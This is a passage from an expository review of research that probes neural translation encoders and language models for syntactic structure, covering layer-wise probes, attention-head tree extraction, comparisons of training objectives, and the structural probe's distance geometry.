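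Measuring distance directly gave a similar result. For the plain word vectors, accuracy fell quickly as the linked words got further apart. Distance reduced accuracy by as much as 25% in the low hidden layers, but by less than 5% in the higher ones. At every distance, each layer did better than the one below it. The deeper layers seem to be needed to work out how distant words are related, since a single LSTM layer can already carry information across the whole sentence.

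How deep the syntax is also depends on what the encoder reads. Belinkov and colleagues trained versions that read whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Pieces gave the best results on both syntactic tasks, especially when they were meaningful units such as "shoot" and "ing". Characters were the best input for word forms but were worse than pieces for syntax, possibly because the encoder has to use some of its layers to assemble words. Consistent with this, adding a third layer improved the character models. They then matched the models that read pieces for Czech-to-English, though the extra layer didn't fully close the gap for English-to-Czech.

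### Would any stack of layers do this?

Belinkov and colleagues probed networks with random weights to check whether later layers are more informative just because they have processed the sentence more times, regardless of what the network has learned. Layer 1 of the untrained network gave higher accuracy than the word vectors, but accuracy dropped sharply in the layers above it. In the trained translation encoders, accuracy kept rising after layer 1.

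The improvement at layer 1 without any training may come from the probe learning grammar from nearby words. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an experiment in which probes predicted parts of speech and supertags quite accurately from untrained LSTMs, whose random states still recorded which words were nearby. A jump between layer 0 and layer 1 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned syntax.

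Blevins and colleagues had no untrained baseline, so some of their 17-point gain on grandparent labels at layer 1 could come from random mixing of neighbouring words. The further gains in layers 2 to 4, of 7 points for grandparents and 11 for great-grandparents, are safer evidence of learning. The study's link test seems weaker evidence, because its only high score was at layer 1.

Belinkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder of the same design. At layer 4, a linear probe labelled about 80% of links correctly from the autoencoder and about 88% from the translation encoders. The autoencoder's accuracy also rose with depth, but more slowly, so the gap grew from layer to layer. Training a deep LSTM on sentences therefore accounts for part of the rise, and training on translation adds to it mainly in the upper layers.

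### Trees from a single attention head

All the encoders so far were recurrent. In a transformer, each layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The standard translation encoder has six layers of eight heads. For each sentence, a head produces a table of weights showing how much each position draws on each of the others.

These tables let researchers look for trees without training a probe, which removes the worry that the probe has learned the grammar itself from annotated trees. However, Mareček and Rosa (2019) warn in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* that above the first layer a position no longer stands for just one word, because its state already contains information from others. Attention to the position of "gate" therefore isn't necessarily attention to the word "gate".

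Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, used the most direct method, building trees from attention weights. They trained transformers to translate from English into seven languages and treated each head's weights as scores for possible links between words. An algorithm then found the tree with the largest total weight. The algorithm needs a starting point, so they supplied the root of the correct tree. They scored the trees on 1,000 sentences by the share of words attached to the right word, this time counting the direction of each link.

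The best head, in the fourth layer of the English-Chinese encoder, scored 38.9%. Linking each word to its neighbour in a simple chain scored 35.1%, random weights scored 10.1%, and a trained parser scored 88.2%. Of the 336 heads in the seven encoders, 16 beat the chain, 15 of them by a point or less. Raganato and Tiedemann also noticed that the higher-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next, much as the chain does, which is why these heads score close to it.

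### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

A single attention head might track syntax without capturing a whole tree. If one head connects verbs to their objects and another connects verbs to their subjects, each will give a bad tree on its own. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, therefore examined one relation at a time. They measured how often a head gave its largest weight to the word that an automatic parser had linked to the current one. Their baseline always picks the linked word's most common relative position, such as one place to the right. A head counts as syntactic if it beats this baseline by at least 10%.

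The table gives the best head's accuracy in two English-Russian encoders, with the baseline after the slash. One encoder was trained on data from WMT, a yearly translation competition, and the other on film and television subtitles.

| From → to | WMT (%) | Subtitles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
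| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The attention heads that track objects find them much more accurately than guessing any fixed position would. Adjectives are a poor test because they usually stand right beside their nouns. For subjects, the encoder trained on subtitles beats the fixed-position baseline by far more than the encoder trained on WMT data does. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because about 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, against 47% in the subtitles, where "I" and "you" are common. A model translating subtitles therefore needs information about the subject more often to choose the right verb form. If they are right, the encoder tracks a relation more closely when the translation depends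 on it.

They also tested which heads could be removed. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. They kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the missing heads. With 10 of the 48 heads left, the WMT model lost only 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle model could be cut to four heads with a loss of 0.25 BLEU, perhaps because its sentences are shorter, averaging eight tokens compared with 24 in the WMT data.

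The last heads to be removed were those with a recognisable function, either syntactic or fixed on a neighbouring position. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that syntactic heads made up 17% of the heads in the full encoder and 40% of those left after three quarters had been removed. As more heads were removed, some that had attended to neighbours began to follow grammatical relations as well. Syntactic heads appeared in every layer except the first, so in this respect a transformer encoder has no single syntactic layer.

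### Building phrases from all the heads

Mareček and Rosa combined the heads rather than judging each separately, and looked for phrases instead of links between words. Their encoders came from models that translated between English, French and German, and had six layers of 16 heads, 96 in all. In about two thirds of the heads, they found runs of several consecutive positions that all attended to the same position. They called these runs balusters because they look like the posts of a staircase railing when the attention weights are plotted. A baluster often covered a phrase, and shorter balusters in one head lay inside longer ones in another, much like the nested phrases of a constituency tree.

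They turned this observation into an algorithm with no trained parts.

1. For each position in each head, keep only the largest attention weight and set the rest to zero.
2. Treat every run of positions that attend to the same place as a possible phrase. Its weight is the average attention within the run, and if several heads contain the same run, their weights are added.
3. Divide each weight by the average for phrases of that length. Otherwise short phrases would dominate, because short runs are much more common.
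4. Find the best binary tree, in which every phrase splits into exactly two parts.

In the last step, the score of the stretch from position $a$ to position $b$ depends on the best place $k$ to split it:

$$s_{a,b} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\max_k \big[(s_{a,k} + w_{a,k}) + (s_{k+1,b} + w_{k+1,b})\big]$$

Here $w$ is the adjusted weight of a phrase and $s$ is the score of the best tree over it, with $s = 1$ for a single position. The algorithm scores short stretches first and reuses the results for longer ones.

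Suppose that in the example sentence some heads have runs over "The dogs", "near the gate" and "The dogs near the gate". Suppose also that these stretches and all single words have an adjusted weight of 1, and all other stretches have a weight of 0. The best score for "The dogs near the gate" is then 0.94, from splitting it after "dogs". For the whole sentence, splitting before "bark" gives (0.94 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.98. Splitting after "dogs", which would wrongly mean that the barking happens near the gate, gives (1 + 1 + 0.94 + 0)/4, or 0.73, because no head has a run over "near the gate bark". The algorithm therefore correctly splits the sentence before "bark". But the two possible splits of "near the gate" tie, because no head has a run over "near the" or "the gate", so the algorithm needs some other way to choose between them.

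Mareček and Rosa scored the trees more leniently than the earlier studies, which used labelled F1. A phrase is correct, whatever its label, if it doesn't cross any phrase in the reference tree, meaning that overlapping phrases must be nested. An automatic parser produced the reference trees for the 1,000 test sentences. Each source language had two encoders, one for each target language.

| Source language | Best simple baseline (F1) | Untrained encoder (F1) | Translation encoders (F1) |
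|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.6 and 32.8 |
| German | 34.8 | 29.3 | 42.6 and 43.6 |
| French | 31.3 | 25.3 | 41.9 and 44.2 |

All six encoders beat both comparisons, and they beat the untrained encoders by at least ten points, so translation training clearly put some phrase structure into the attention weights. However, the weights capture only a small part of the tree. In one example, the extracted tree separated "their plants" from "have been damaged" at the top level, although these are a subject and its verb.

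The margin for English is also less secure than it looks. The simple baselines were balanced trees, which repeatedly split a sentence roughly in half. English reference trees mostly branch to the right, as Mareček and Rosa point out, so a tree that always splits off the first word would probably have been a harder baseline.

Finally, they used the references for 100 sentences to select the most useful heads, adding one at a time. This raised F1 by 3 to 10 points, though they think the selection may overfit the test data. On average, 36% of the selected heads came from the first layer, 3% from the second, 10% each from the third and fourth, and about 20% each from the fifth and sixth. The first layer typically has short runs, while the last two often have runs of many lengths. So small phrases seem to appear in the attention weights at the bottom of the encoder and larger ones near the top,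 much as parent and great-grandparent labels did in the LSTM.

### Syntax in the transformer's hidden states

Raganato and Tiedemann also probed the hidden states, which hold the information that attention has moved. Their classifier was highly nonlinear. It was a new decoder layer with an attention head and a feed-forward network, so it could gather information from the whole sentence before choosing a label. They trained it for part-of-speech tagging and for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases that aren't nested.

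Raganato and Tiedemann found shallow syntax (parts of speech and chunks) in every layer, usually most of it in the lower and middle ones. For the English-German encoder, precision on parts of speech rose from 91.1% at layer 1 to 93.2% at layer 3, then fell to 87.8% at layer 6. Chunking peaked at 93.9% in layers 3 and 4. Tagging word meanings tended to work better in higher layers. They conclude that lower layers encode more syntax and higher layers more semantics.

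This doesn't necessarily contradict Belinkov and colleagues, who found syntax at the top of the LSTM, because the tasks differ. Parts of speech peaked early in the LSTMs too, while supertags, link types and higher ancestor labels needed the deeper layers. Raganato and Tiedemann didn't test any of those last three.

The fall in the upper layers may also have happened because those layers make it harder to keep track of positions, even though they may still contain the parts of speech. The classifier wrote out a sequence of labels and had to get the number of labels right by itself. In the English-German part-of-speech test, it produced the wrong number for 4.5% of sentences at layer 3 and 24.1% at layer 6. A linear probe applied to one word at a time would not have had this problem.

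Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, compared the states of recurrent and transformer encoders without a classifier. They ran 100,000 sentences through a two-layer LSTM and a six-layer transformer. For each occurrence of a word, they found the ten others whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction. They compared the parse trees of the smallest phrases around these words, ignoring the words themselves.

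The LSTM's neighbours were more alike in syntax. For the encoders that read English, the average precision of the match between trees was 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.31 for the transformer. For German, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.12 and 0.11. The transformer translated better, and its neighbours were much closer in meaning. On the English side, 67% of them were related to the original word in the dictionary WordNet, for example as synonyms, compared with 24% for the LSTM.

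This method detects the information that most affects which vectors are similar, and can miss other information they contain. If most of a state's numbers reflect the word's meaning, its neighbours will be words with similar meanings, even if a smaller set of numbers encodes the word's place in the tree perfectly. A linear probe can use that smaller set and ignore the rest. Ghader and Monz also took the transformer's states only from the top layer, so a lower layer might have done better. Their result shows only that syntax has less influence on which of the transformer's states are similar, not that transformers encode less syntax.

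### What newer studies test

Limisiewicz and Mareček compared layers across many of these experiments. In translation transformers, they found the most syntactic attention near the top of the encoder, whereas in language models the middle layers were the most syntactic. They point out that the two results may agree, because a translation network also has a decoder, so the top of its encoder is roughly the middle of the whole network. But their evidence for the encoder is weak. It comes from the trees of Raganato and Tiedemann, where the heads averaged only 17.5% to 24.0% even in the best layers, well below the 35.1% for a chain of neighbouring words.

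More recent work on syntax by layer also studies language models. *Derivational Probing* (2025) follows how small pieces of a dependency tree combine into larger ones from layer to layer, and Vigneaux and colleagues fit a separate structural probe at each stage of the network. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found that structural probes in 13 models improved up to a plateau in the middle layers and then got somewhat worse. Peak UUAS was between 56% and 67%.

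Translation models have meanwhile become multilingual. Belinkov and colleagues got an early indication of how this affects syntax when they trained one encoder on four source languages. Accuracy on Czech link types rose from 90.6% to 91.8%, but it fell to 88.7% when they doubled the size of the states. Meta's NLLB-200 models translate directly among 200 languages. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, studied the 12-layer encoder of a 600-million-parameter version, using words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The average similarity between vectors for the same concept in different languages rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last.

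These experiments study word meanings. Mathewson presented each word either alone or in a fixed English sentence, "I saw a … near the river", which put even verbs and pronouns in a noun's place. The grammatical structure around the word never changed, so the rise in similarity does not show whether the encoder represents parse trees. Testing that would require varied sentences with annotated trees, as in the studies of language models.

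## Does learning to translate produce the syntax?

Belinkov and colleagues' comparisons with an autoencoder and an untrained network suggest that training on translation adds syntax to an encoder. To find out how much translation contributes compared with other training, researchers have changed the training task or the target language and kept everything else as similar as possible.

### Four training tasks on the same sentences

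Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared English-to-German translation with three tasks that need only English text: language modelling (predicting each word from the words before it), skip-thought (predicting a neighbouring sentence) and autoencoding. All the networks could learn from the English side of the same 5 million sentence pairs. The three English-only tasks had another 58 million sentences available.

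The networks were two-layer LSTMs that produced 1,000 numbers per word in each layer, 500 from each reading direction. A language model can't read in both directions, because its input would include the word it has to predict. Zhang and Bowman therefore trained one language model forwards and another backwards, and joined their states. They also trained a forward-only model with 1,000 units.

The probe had one non-linear hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted a word's part of speech or supertag from that word's state alone. Zhang and Bowman trained it on all the annotated sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for networks trained on 5 million sentences. Each figure is for the network's better hidden layer and its better version, with or without attention.

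| Training task | Part of speech, all annotations | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all annotations | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most-frequent-label baseline) | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| None (random weights) | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Language modelling, forwards only | 94.7 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
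| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |

Translation did much better than autoencoding and skip-thought, so running sentences through an LSTM doesn't fully explain its results. More data didn't close the gap. Skip-thought reached 90.3% on supertags with 63 million sentences, still below the 91.4% that translation reached with 1 million.

The two-directional language models did better. Trained on only 1 million sentences, they scored 96.4% on parts of speech and 92.5% on supertags, slightly more than translation with 5 million. These leads are under half a point, and Zhang and Bowman list only one trained network for each setting, so chance could account for them. The leads grow to 0.9 and 1.6 points when the probe has 1% of the annotations. The evidence that translation is worse is weaker than the paper's title suggests. But it seems safe to conclude that translation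 has no advantage over language modelling on these labels, even though translation needs sentence pairs and language modelling doesn't.

Zhang and Bowman think language models may have done well because they make a prediction at every word, as the probes do. A translation encoder gets its training signal only through the decoder. Unlike the translation encoders, the language models also started each training sentence from their final state after the previous one.

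Reading direction can matter more than the training task. The forward-only language model did worse on supertags than a two-directional network with random weights. This makes sense because the supertag of a word like "near" depends partly on the phrase to its right, which a forward-only network hasn't read yet.

### Why random weights do so well

With all the annotations, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the best network on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. With 1% of them, roughly 400 sentences, it fell below the baseline on both tasks, while the translation encoder lost only 3 points on parts of speech and 11 on supertags.

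Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words. A random LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours arbitrarily but consistently, so the state for "bark" after "the" differs from the state for "bark" after "gate". With enough annotated sentences, a probe can learn that the first pattern goes with nouns and the second with verbs. With 400 sentences, it doesn't see most of the combinations, and the mixing can then hurt accuracy by making familiar words look unfamiliar. On parts of speech, the random word vectors fed into the untrained network gave 79.5%, better than either hidden layer.

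To test the idea, they trained a probe to take the state for one word and name the word a fixed number of places away. Given the state for "gate", it might have to name "near", the word two places earlier. The possible answers were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probe did better with states from the untrained LSTM than with states from any trained network.

Grammar is therefore easier to recover from trained networks than from random ones, even though the exact neighbouring words are harder to recover. The trained networks' advantage can't come from a better record of those words, so they must represent something more general, perhaps that "near" and "behind" are the same kind of word. The test shows that the tagging probe could have used the neighbouring words in the random states, not that it did. But the collapse with 1% of the annotations is what one would expect if it did.

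The first layer was better for immediate neighbours and the second for more distant words, most clearly in the untrained networks. Adding layers to an LSTM therefore widens the context that each state reflects, even without training. This may partly explain why local labels tend to be recovered best from the encoder's lower layers and broader ones from its higher layers.

How well a probe does with random weights also depends on the type of network. Conneau and colleagues tested a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with its close neighbours, layer by layer, instead of reading the sentence in order. A non-linear probe's accuracy on top-level phrases rose from 47.5% with random weights to 81.7% after the encoder was trained on translation into German. The LSTM that used its last state did equally well after training but gained less than 6 points, because it started at 76.3%. The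 improvement over random weights is therefore a poor measure of how much syntax an encoder ends up with.

A more recent experiment gives an idea of what random recurrent networks can't do. In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale* (2025), Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues built language models with frozen random weights and trained only the linear output layer. They tested how often the models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. Their largest model, with 65,536 units, scored 60.5%, while an ordinary LSTM with 512 units, trained on the same 100 million words or so, scored 67.8%. The random model did beat a transformer trained on the same text (58.7%), but that transformer had only one pass through a small dataset. OpenAI's fully trained GPT-2 scored 82.2%.

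### Does the target language matter?

Target languages differ in how much English grammar a translator has to work out. French verbs agree with their subjects in number, for example, whereas Chinese verbs don't change form. If encoders kept only the syntax their target language required, the syntax that probes find should vary with the target language.

Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, tested this with about 11 million United Nations sentences in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They trained five networks to translate from English, one into each of the other languages, and a sixth to reproduce the English. All six encoders therefore read the same sentences. Each encoder was a four-layer LSTM that read from left to right, and each decoder used attention.

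The probes were non-linear, with one hidden layer of 500 units, and took the encoder's top layer as input. They predicted parts of speech and three levels of ancestor labels, as in Blevins and colleagues' experiment. Chang and Rafferty trained 20 probes for each combination of encoder and label to average out random variation.

All five translation encoders beat the most-frequent-label baseline on the three ancestor labels, but the autoencoder didn't do so consistently. The translation encoders' accuracies differed by less than 2 points on each label. Their translation quality varied far more, with BLEU scores from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. BLEU scores aren't strictly comparable across languages, since they depend on how each language forms and separates words, but this is a very wide range.

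The five encoders also did well and poorly on the same phrase labels. Chang and Rafferty computed an F1 score for each label, and the scores of any two encoders correlated above 0.98 for parents and above 0.99 for the two higher levels. Label frequency alone doesn't explain this. Noun phrases made up 25% of the grandparent labels and questions only 0.6%, but their F1 scores were similar (0.59 to 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.61).

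These results agree with the earlier studies that found little difference between French, German and Finnish as target languages. The convolutional encoder of Conneau and colleagues is a partial exception, since it scored 77.6% on top-level phrases when trained to translate into French, about four points less than with German or Finnish. This gap could also be explained by the French network happening to train badly, especially as the LSTMs had no such gap.

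Surprisingly, every encoder in Chang and Rafferty's study scored slightly below the baseline on parts of speech. They suggest that parts of speech may be less useful for translation than other features. This is hard to reconcile with the 96% that Zhang and Bowman got from a translation encoder, or with the four-layer encoder of Blevins and colleagues, whose top layer beat a similar baseline by 4 points. Chang and Rafferty used one-directional encoders, probed only the top layer, and trained on United Nations documents but tested on news, web text and conversation. They varied none of these, so the cause remains unknown.

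### Which sentences the encoders get wrong

Chang and Rafferty then compared the 50 sentences with the highest accuracy on great-grandparent labels, averaged over the five translation encoders, with the 50 sentences with the lowest. Accuracy was about 95% in the highest group and 31% in the lowest.

Sixteen of the worst sentences, and none of the best, left out a form of "to be" or contained an appositive. "He pronounced the homework finished", for example, leaves out "was". An appositive is a second noun phrase that describes the first, as in "Grant, the star baker", which leaves out "who is". The best sentences more often had words that mark the structure. Of the best sentences, 26 contained an infinitive with "to" and 13 contained a negation, compared with 5 and 4 of the worst. Chang and Rafferty conclude that the encoders rely on explicit grammatical cues.

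The encoders could also handle a sentence inside another sentence if a cue came first. Nine of the best sentences had this structure, and six of those omitted "that", as in "The dog wished he was taller". In five of those six, the verb usually introduces a clause, so it was probably the cue.

Length complicates this comparison, because the worst sentences averaged 21.7 words and the best only 9.3. Longer sentences have more room for an appositive and usually have deeper trees. But length can't explain why infinitives and negations were more common in the shorter group, so explicit cues probably do matter. The encoder's reading direction causes a different problem. Ten of the worst sentences put the inner sentence before the verb that introduces it, as in "The dogs bark, said Alex", which a left-to-right encoder can't anticipate.

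The failures might mean that translation doesn't require the missing structure. If so, a network trained to predict the labels should do well on the same sentences. Chang and Rafferty trained LSTMs of the same design to predict the labels, using the roughly 160,000 annotated words they had used to train the probes. These LSTMs were less accurate on all three ancestor labels than the probes on the translation encoders, probably because they were trained on so few words, while the translation encoders had already learned from 11 million sentences. But the two kinds of network tended to fail on the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.84 between their accuracies.

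So the failures probably have more to do with left-to-right LSTMs, or with predicting labels from half a sentence, than with translation. This also makes the result on target languages less decisive. If the network's design limits how much syntax any of the encoders can hold, they will look alike even when their target languages need different amounts.

The last comparison was with a probabilistic context-free grammar, which gives each rule a probability so that a parser can choose the most likely tree. Chang and Rafferty trained the parser on the trees of partial sentences, to match what a left-to-right encoder has read at each word. Overall, the parser was 7 to 9 points less accurate than the networks. Its accuracy on individual sentences correlated only 0.61 with that of the translation encoders, about the same as for the simple baseline (0.60). On the 50 worst sentences, however, it beat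 the translation encoders by 9 points.

Chang and Rafferty take this as a sign that recurrent networks are limited in the syntax they can learn. But part of the 9 points must come from how they picked the sentences. They chose the ones on which the translation encoders did worst, so almost any other model would look good by comparison. Even the directly trained LSTMs, which were worse overall, beat the translation encoders on these sentences by about 3 points. The parser's 6-point lead over those LSTMs is better evidence, though it still has some of the same bias, because the two kinds of network fail on similar sentences.

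### Vectors from translation and from language models

In 2017, researchers began to use translation encoders to supply word vectors for other language systems. They took these vectors, called CoVe, from the top layer of a two-layer bidirectional LSTM trained to translate English into German. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared CoVe with vectors from three kinds of language model: ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM; GPT, a transformer that reads from left to right; and BERT, a transformer that reads the whole sentence and fills in missing words.

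Their method, edge probing, tests one phrase or one link at a time. The probe receives only the vectors of the words in a known phrase, or of two words known to be linked, and predicts the label, so it does not recover the tree itself. The probe is non-linear. It pools the vectors in each phrase with learned weights and passes the result through a small network with hidden layers.

The table shows F1 scores, first for the context-free word vectors that enter each encoder and then for the full vectors.

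| Vectors | Phrase labels, input only | Phrase labels, full | Link labels, input only | Link labels, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe (translation) | 56.1 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 83.6 |
| ELMo | 69.1 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 93.9 |
| GPT | 65.1 | 84.6 | 77.7 | 94.1 |
| BERT, large version | 69.0 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 95.4 |

CoVe comes last on both tasks, but Tenney and colleagues stress that the models also differ in architecture and in the amount and type of training text. CoVe also starts from the weakest inputs. On phrase labels, its encoder improves on those inputs by 25 points, compared with 15 for ELMo's, although a low start leaves more room for improvement.

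CoVe also differs from the other three models in the layers used. It joins the encoder's top layer to the input vectors, whereas the other three were scored using a weighted mixture of all layers, with weights learned for each task. Tenney and colleagues also tested the two transformers with only the top layer and the inputs, as in CoVe. On phrase labels, GPT then scored 81.3 and the large BERT 80.1, no better than CoVe's 81.6. On link labels, they scored 92.1 and 91.5, still about 8 points above CoVe. The choice of layers may therefore explain the gap on phrase labels, but the gap on link labels needs another explanation.

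Link labels are probably the more demanding test. When Tenney and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's input vectors and let it combine each word with the two on either side, it matched the full ELMo on phrase labels, so much of the information needed to label a known phrase is evidently in nearby words. On links, this local probe got worse quickly as the distance between the two linked words grew, while the full ELMo lost only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight positions further apart. It is impossible to tell from this comparison whether CoVe lags on links because of translation, its smaller network or its 7 million training sentences.

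### How the training task shapes the layers

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, removed most of these differences. They trained the same six-layer transformer on the same data, from the same initial weights, for three tasks: translation, left-to-right language modelling and masked language modelling, in which the network restores hidden or altered words. They then estimated how much information each layer's vectors carried about the input word, and checked whether nearby vectors belonged to words with the same properties. Neither analysis used a trained probe.

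In the left-to-right language model, information about the current word declined from layer to layer as information about the next word built up. In the masked model, information about the current word declined at first, then recovered in the top two layers, where the network has to predict that word. In the translation encoder, it declined slowly, and the changes from one layer to the next became steadily smaller. This is probably because the encoder's top layer only has to supply the decoder with information about the source sentence, for which the exact word remains useful, whereas the language models' top layers have to predict a word.

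Syntactic information changed in a similar way. In the higher layers of the masked model, vectors close together were less likely to share a supertag. The left-to-right model first gained information about the part of the supertag that concerns preceding words, then lost it as it formed its prediction of the next word. Voita and colleagues use this to explain why Blevins and colleagues found that phrase labels became easier to predict all the way up a translation encoder, but only up to a certain layer in a deep language model. They also suggest that the untrained LSTM retains information about neighbouring words well because no training has pushed it to discard information about its input.

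A comparison of top layers therefore favours translation, which may explain a later result that seems to contradict Zhang and Bowman. In *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained five transformers on the same text in six languages, about 196 million sentences in all. They then froze the models and trained a classifier on their final vectors, using the encoder's output for models with a separate decoder. They describe the classifier only as a "classification head", so the scores aren't clear evidence of linear encoding. On English parts of speech, accuracy was 92.2% for the translation encoder, 69.1% for a left-to-right language model and 37.9% for a masked language model.

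The model's design accounts for some of this. An encoder-decoder trained to repair damaged text instead of translating scored 78.9%, also well above the language models without a separate encoder. A single network trained to produce a sentence and then its translation scored 63.0%, less than the plain left-to-right model. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights on the tagging task, the translation and masked models both reached 96.0%. Translation seems to leave parts of speech easy to read at the top of an encoder, provided that a separate decoder generates the text. Li and colleagues call their evidence tentative because they trained each model only once.

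Across these studies, grammatical labels are reliably easier to decode from the representations of models trained to translate than from those of models trained to copy, whatever the target language. No comparison shows that translation teaches more syntax than language modelling once the choice of layers is taken into account. The evidence that language modelling teaches more mostly consists of small differences or comparisons between unequal models.

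There is reason to expect language modelling to teach syntax better than translation does. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fit two different rules. One rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different results. "The dogs that don't bark do bite" should become "Do the dogs that don't bark bite?", but the second rule moves "don't" instead. Language models chose the right auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some runs were perfect, while none of the five encoder-decoder runs was perfect. The language models had to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, whereas the encoder-decoders, like translation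 networks, were trained only on the output. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that modelling whole sentences makes the main-clause rule the simpler one to learn. However, they measured behaviour and didn't probe hidden states, and real translation data would contain many sentences that rule out the wrong rule.

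## Can one linear map recover a whole tree?

Linear probes on translation encoders have mostly predicted labels. Recovering a whole tree also requires deciding which words to link. The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning does this with a single trained matrix. Applied to BERT's hidden states, it finds about four fifths of the links in English sentences, and later studies have extended it to other languages and to directed, labelled trees. But all this evidence comes from language models, and the probe is much less reliable for words that are far apart.

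### From distances to a tree

The method relies on the fact that distances determine a tree. If the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, joining every pair of words at distance one recovers the tree, apart from the direction of its links. So if the distances between a network's word vectors matched the distances in the tree, the vectors would contain the whole tree, again apart from the direction of its links.

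Raw distances between hidden states are unlikely to match, because the states also reflect the words' meanings and much else. The probe therefore multiplies every hidden state by a matrix $B$ and then takes the squared distance:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$$

A hidden state in the large version of BERT has 1,024 numbers. If $B$ has $k$ rows, it turns each word into a point with $k$ coordinates. Training adjusts only $B$, and the same $B$ has to work for every sentence. The aim is to minimise

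$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\,\Big|$$

where $d_T(w_i,w_j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the reference tree of sentence $s$, and $|s|$ is the number of words. Every pair counts, including words at opposite ends of the tree. Dividing by $|s|^2$, the number of pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating.

The parse of a new sentence is its minimum spanning tree, the tree with the smallest total distance. One standard way to find it is to go through the word pairs from closest to furthest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect its two words.

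The map is linear, but the comparison between words isn't. Written out, the squared distance is

$$\|Bh_i\|^2+\|Bh_j\|^2-2\,(Bh_i)\cdot(Bh_j)$$

The last term multiplies the two states, which a linear classifier on their concatenation can't do. This step has no weights of its own, so everything the probe learns from annotated trees is in the linear map.

### Three words on a grid

Take "dogs", "bark" and "gate" from "The dogs near the gate bark", and suppose that $B$ places them at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

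| Pair | Squared distance | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, bark | 1² + 0² = 1 | 1 |
| dogs, gate | 0² + 1² = 1 | 1 |
| bark, gate | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2 |

The squared distances equal the tree distances exactly. The spanning tree takes the first two pairs and leaves out the third, even though "gate" and "bark" are next to each other in the sentence. (The link counts follow Universal Dependencies, whereas Hewitt and Manning used Stanford Dependencies.)

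With ordinary distances, these three words could still get the right values if they lay on a line with "dogs" in the middle. But the fourth word, "The", is one link from "dogs" and two from both "bark" and "gate", so "dogs" would have to be halfway between "The" and each of those words. That would put "bark" and "gate" at the same point. Squared distances avoid this problem because "The" can go in a third direction, at (0,0,1).

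Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that the words of any tree can be positioned so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. They place one word at the origin, then place each new word one unit from the word it attaches to, in a direction perpendicular to all those used so far. Two words separated by $m$ links are then $m$ perpendicular unit steps apart, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is $m$. Each link uses one direction, so a tree of $n$ words needs $n-1$ directions.

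The example needs five dimensions. The link between "near" and "gate" lies along the fourth, so "near" is at (0,1,0,1,0), while "bark" is at (1,0,0,0,0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the three links on the path from "near" through "gate" and "dogs" to "bark".

Hewitt and Manning had squared the distances because it worked better, and left the reason open. The proof by Coenen and colleagues offers a reason. They also showed that if the distances are raised to any power below two, some trees have no exact embedding. For powers above two, an exact embedding always exists, but they knew of no simple way to describe it. Squaring affects how well training can fit $B$, but not how a tree is read off from given distances, because it never changes which of two pairs is closer.

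### What the low rank adds

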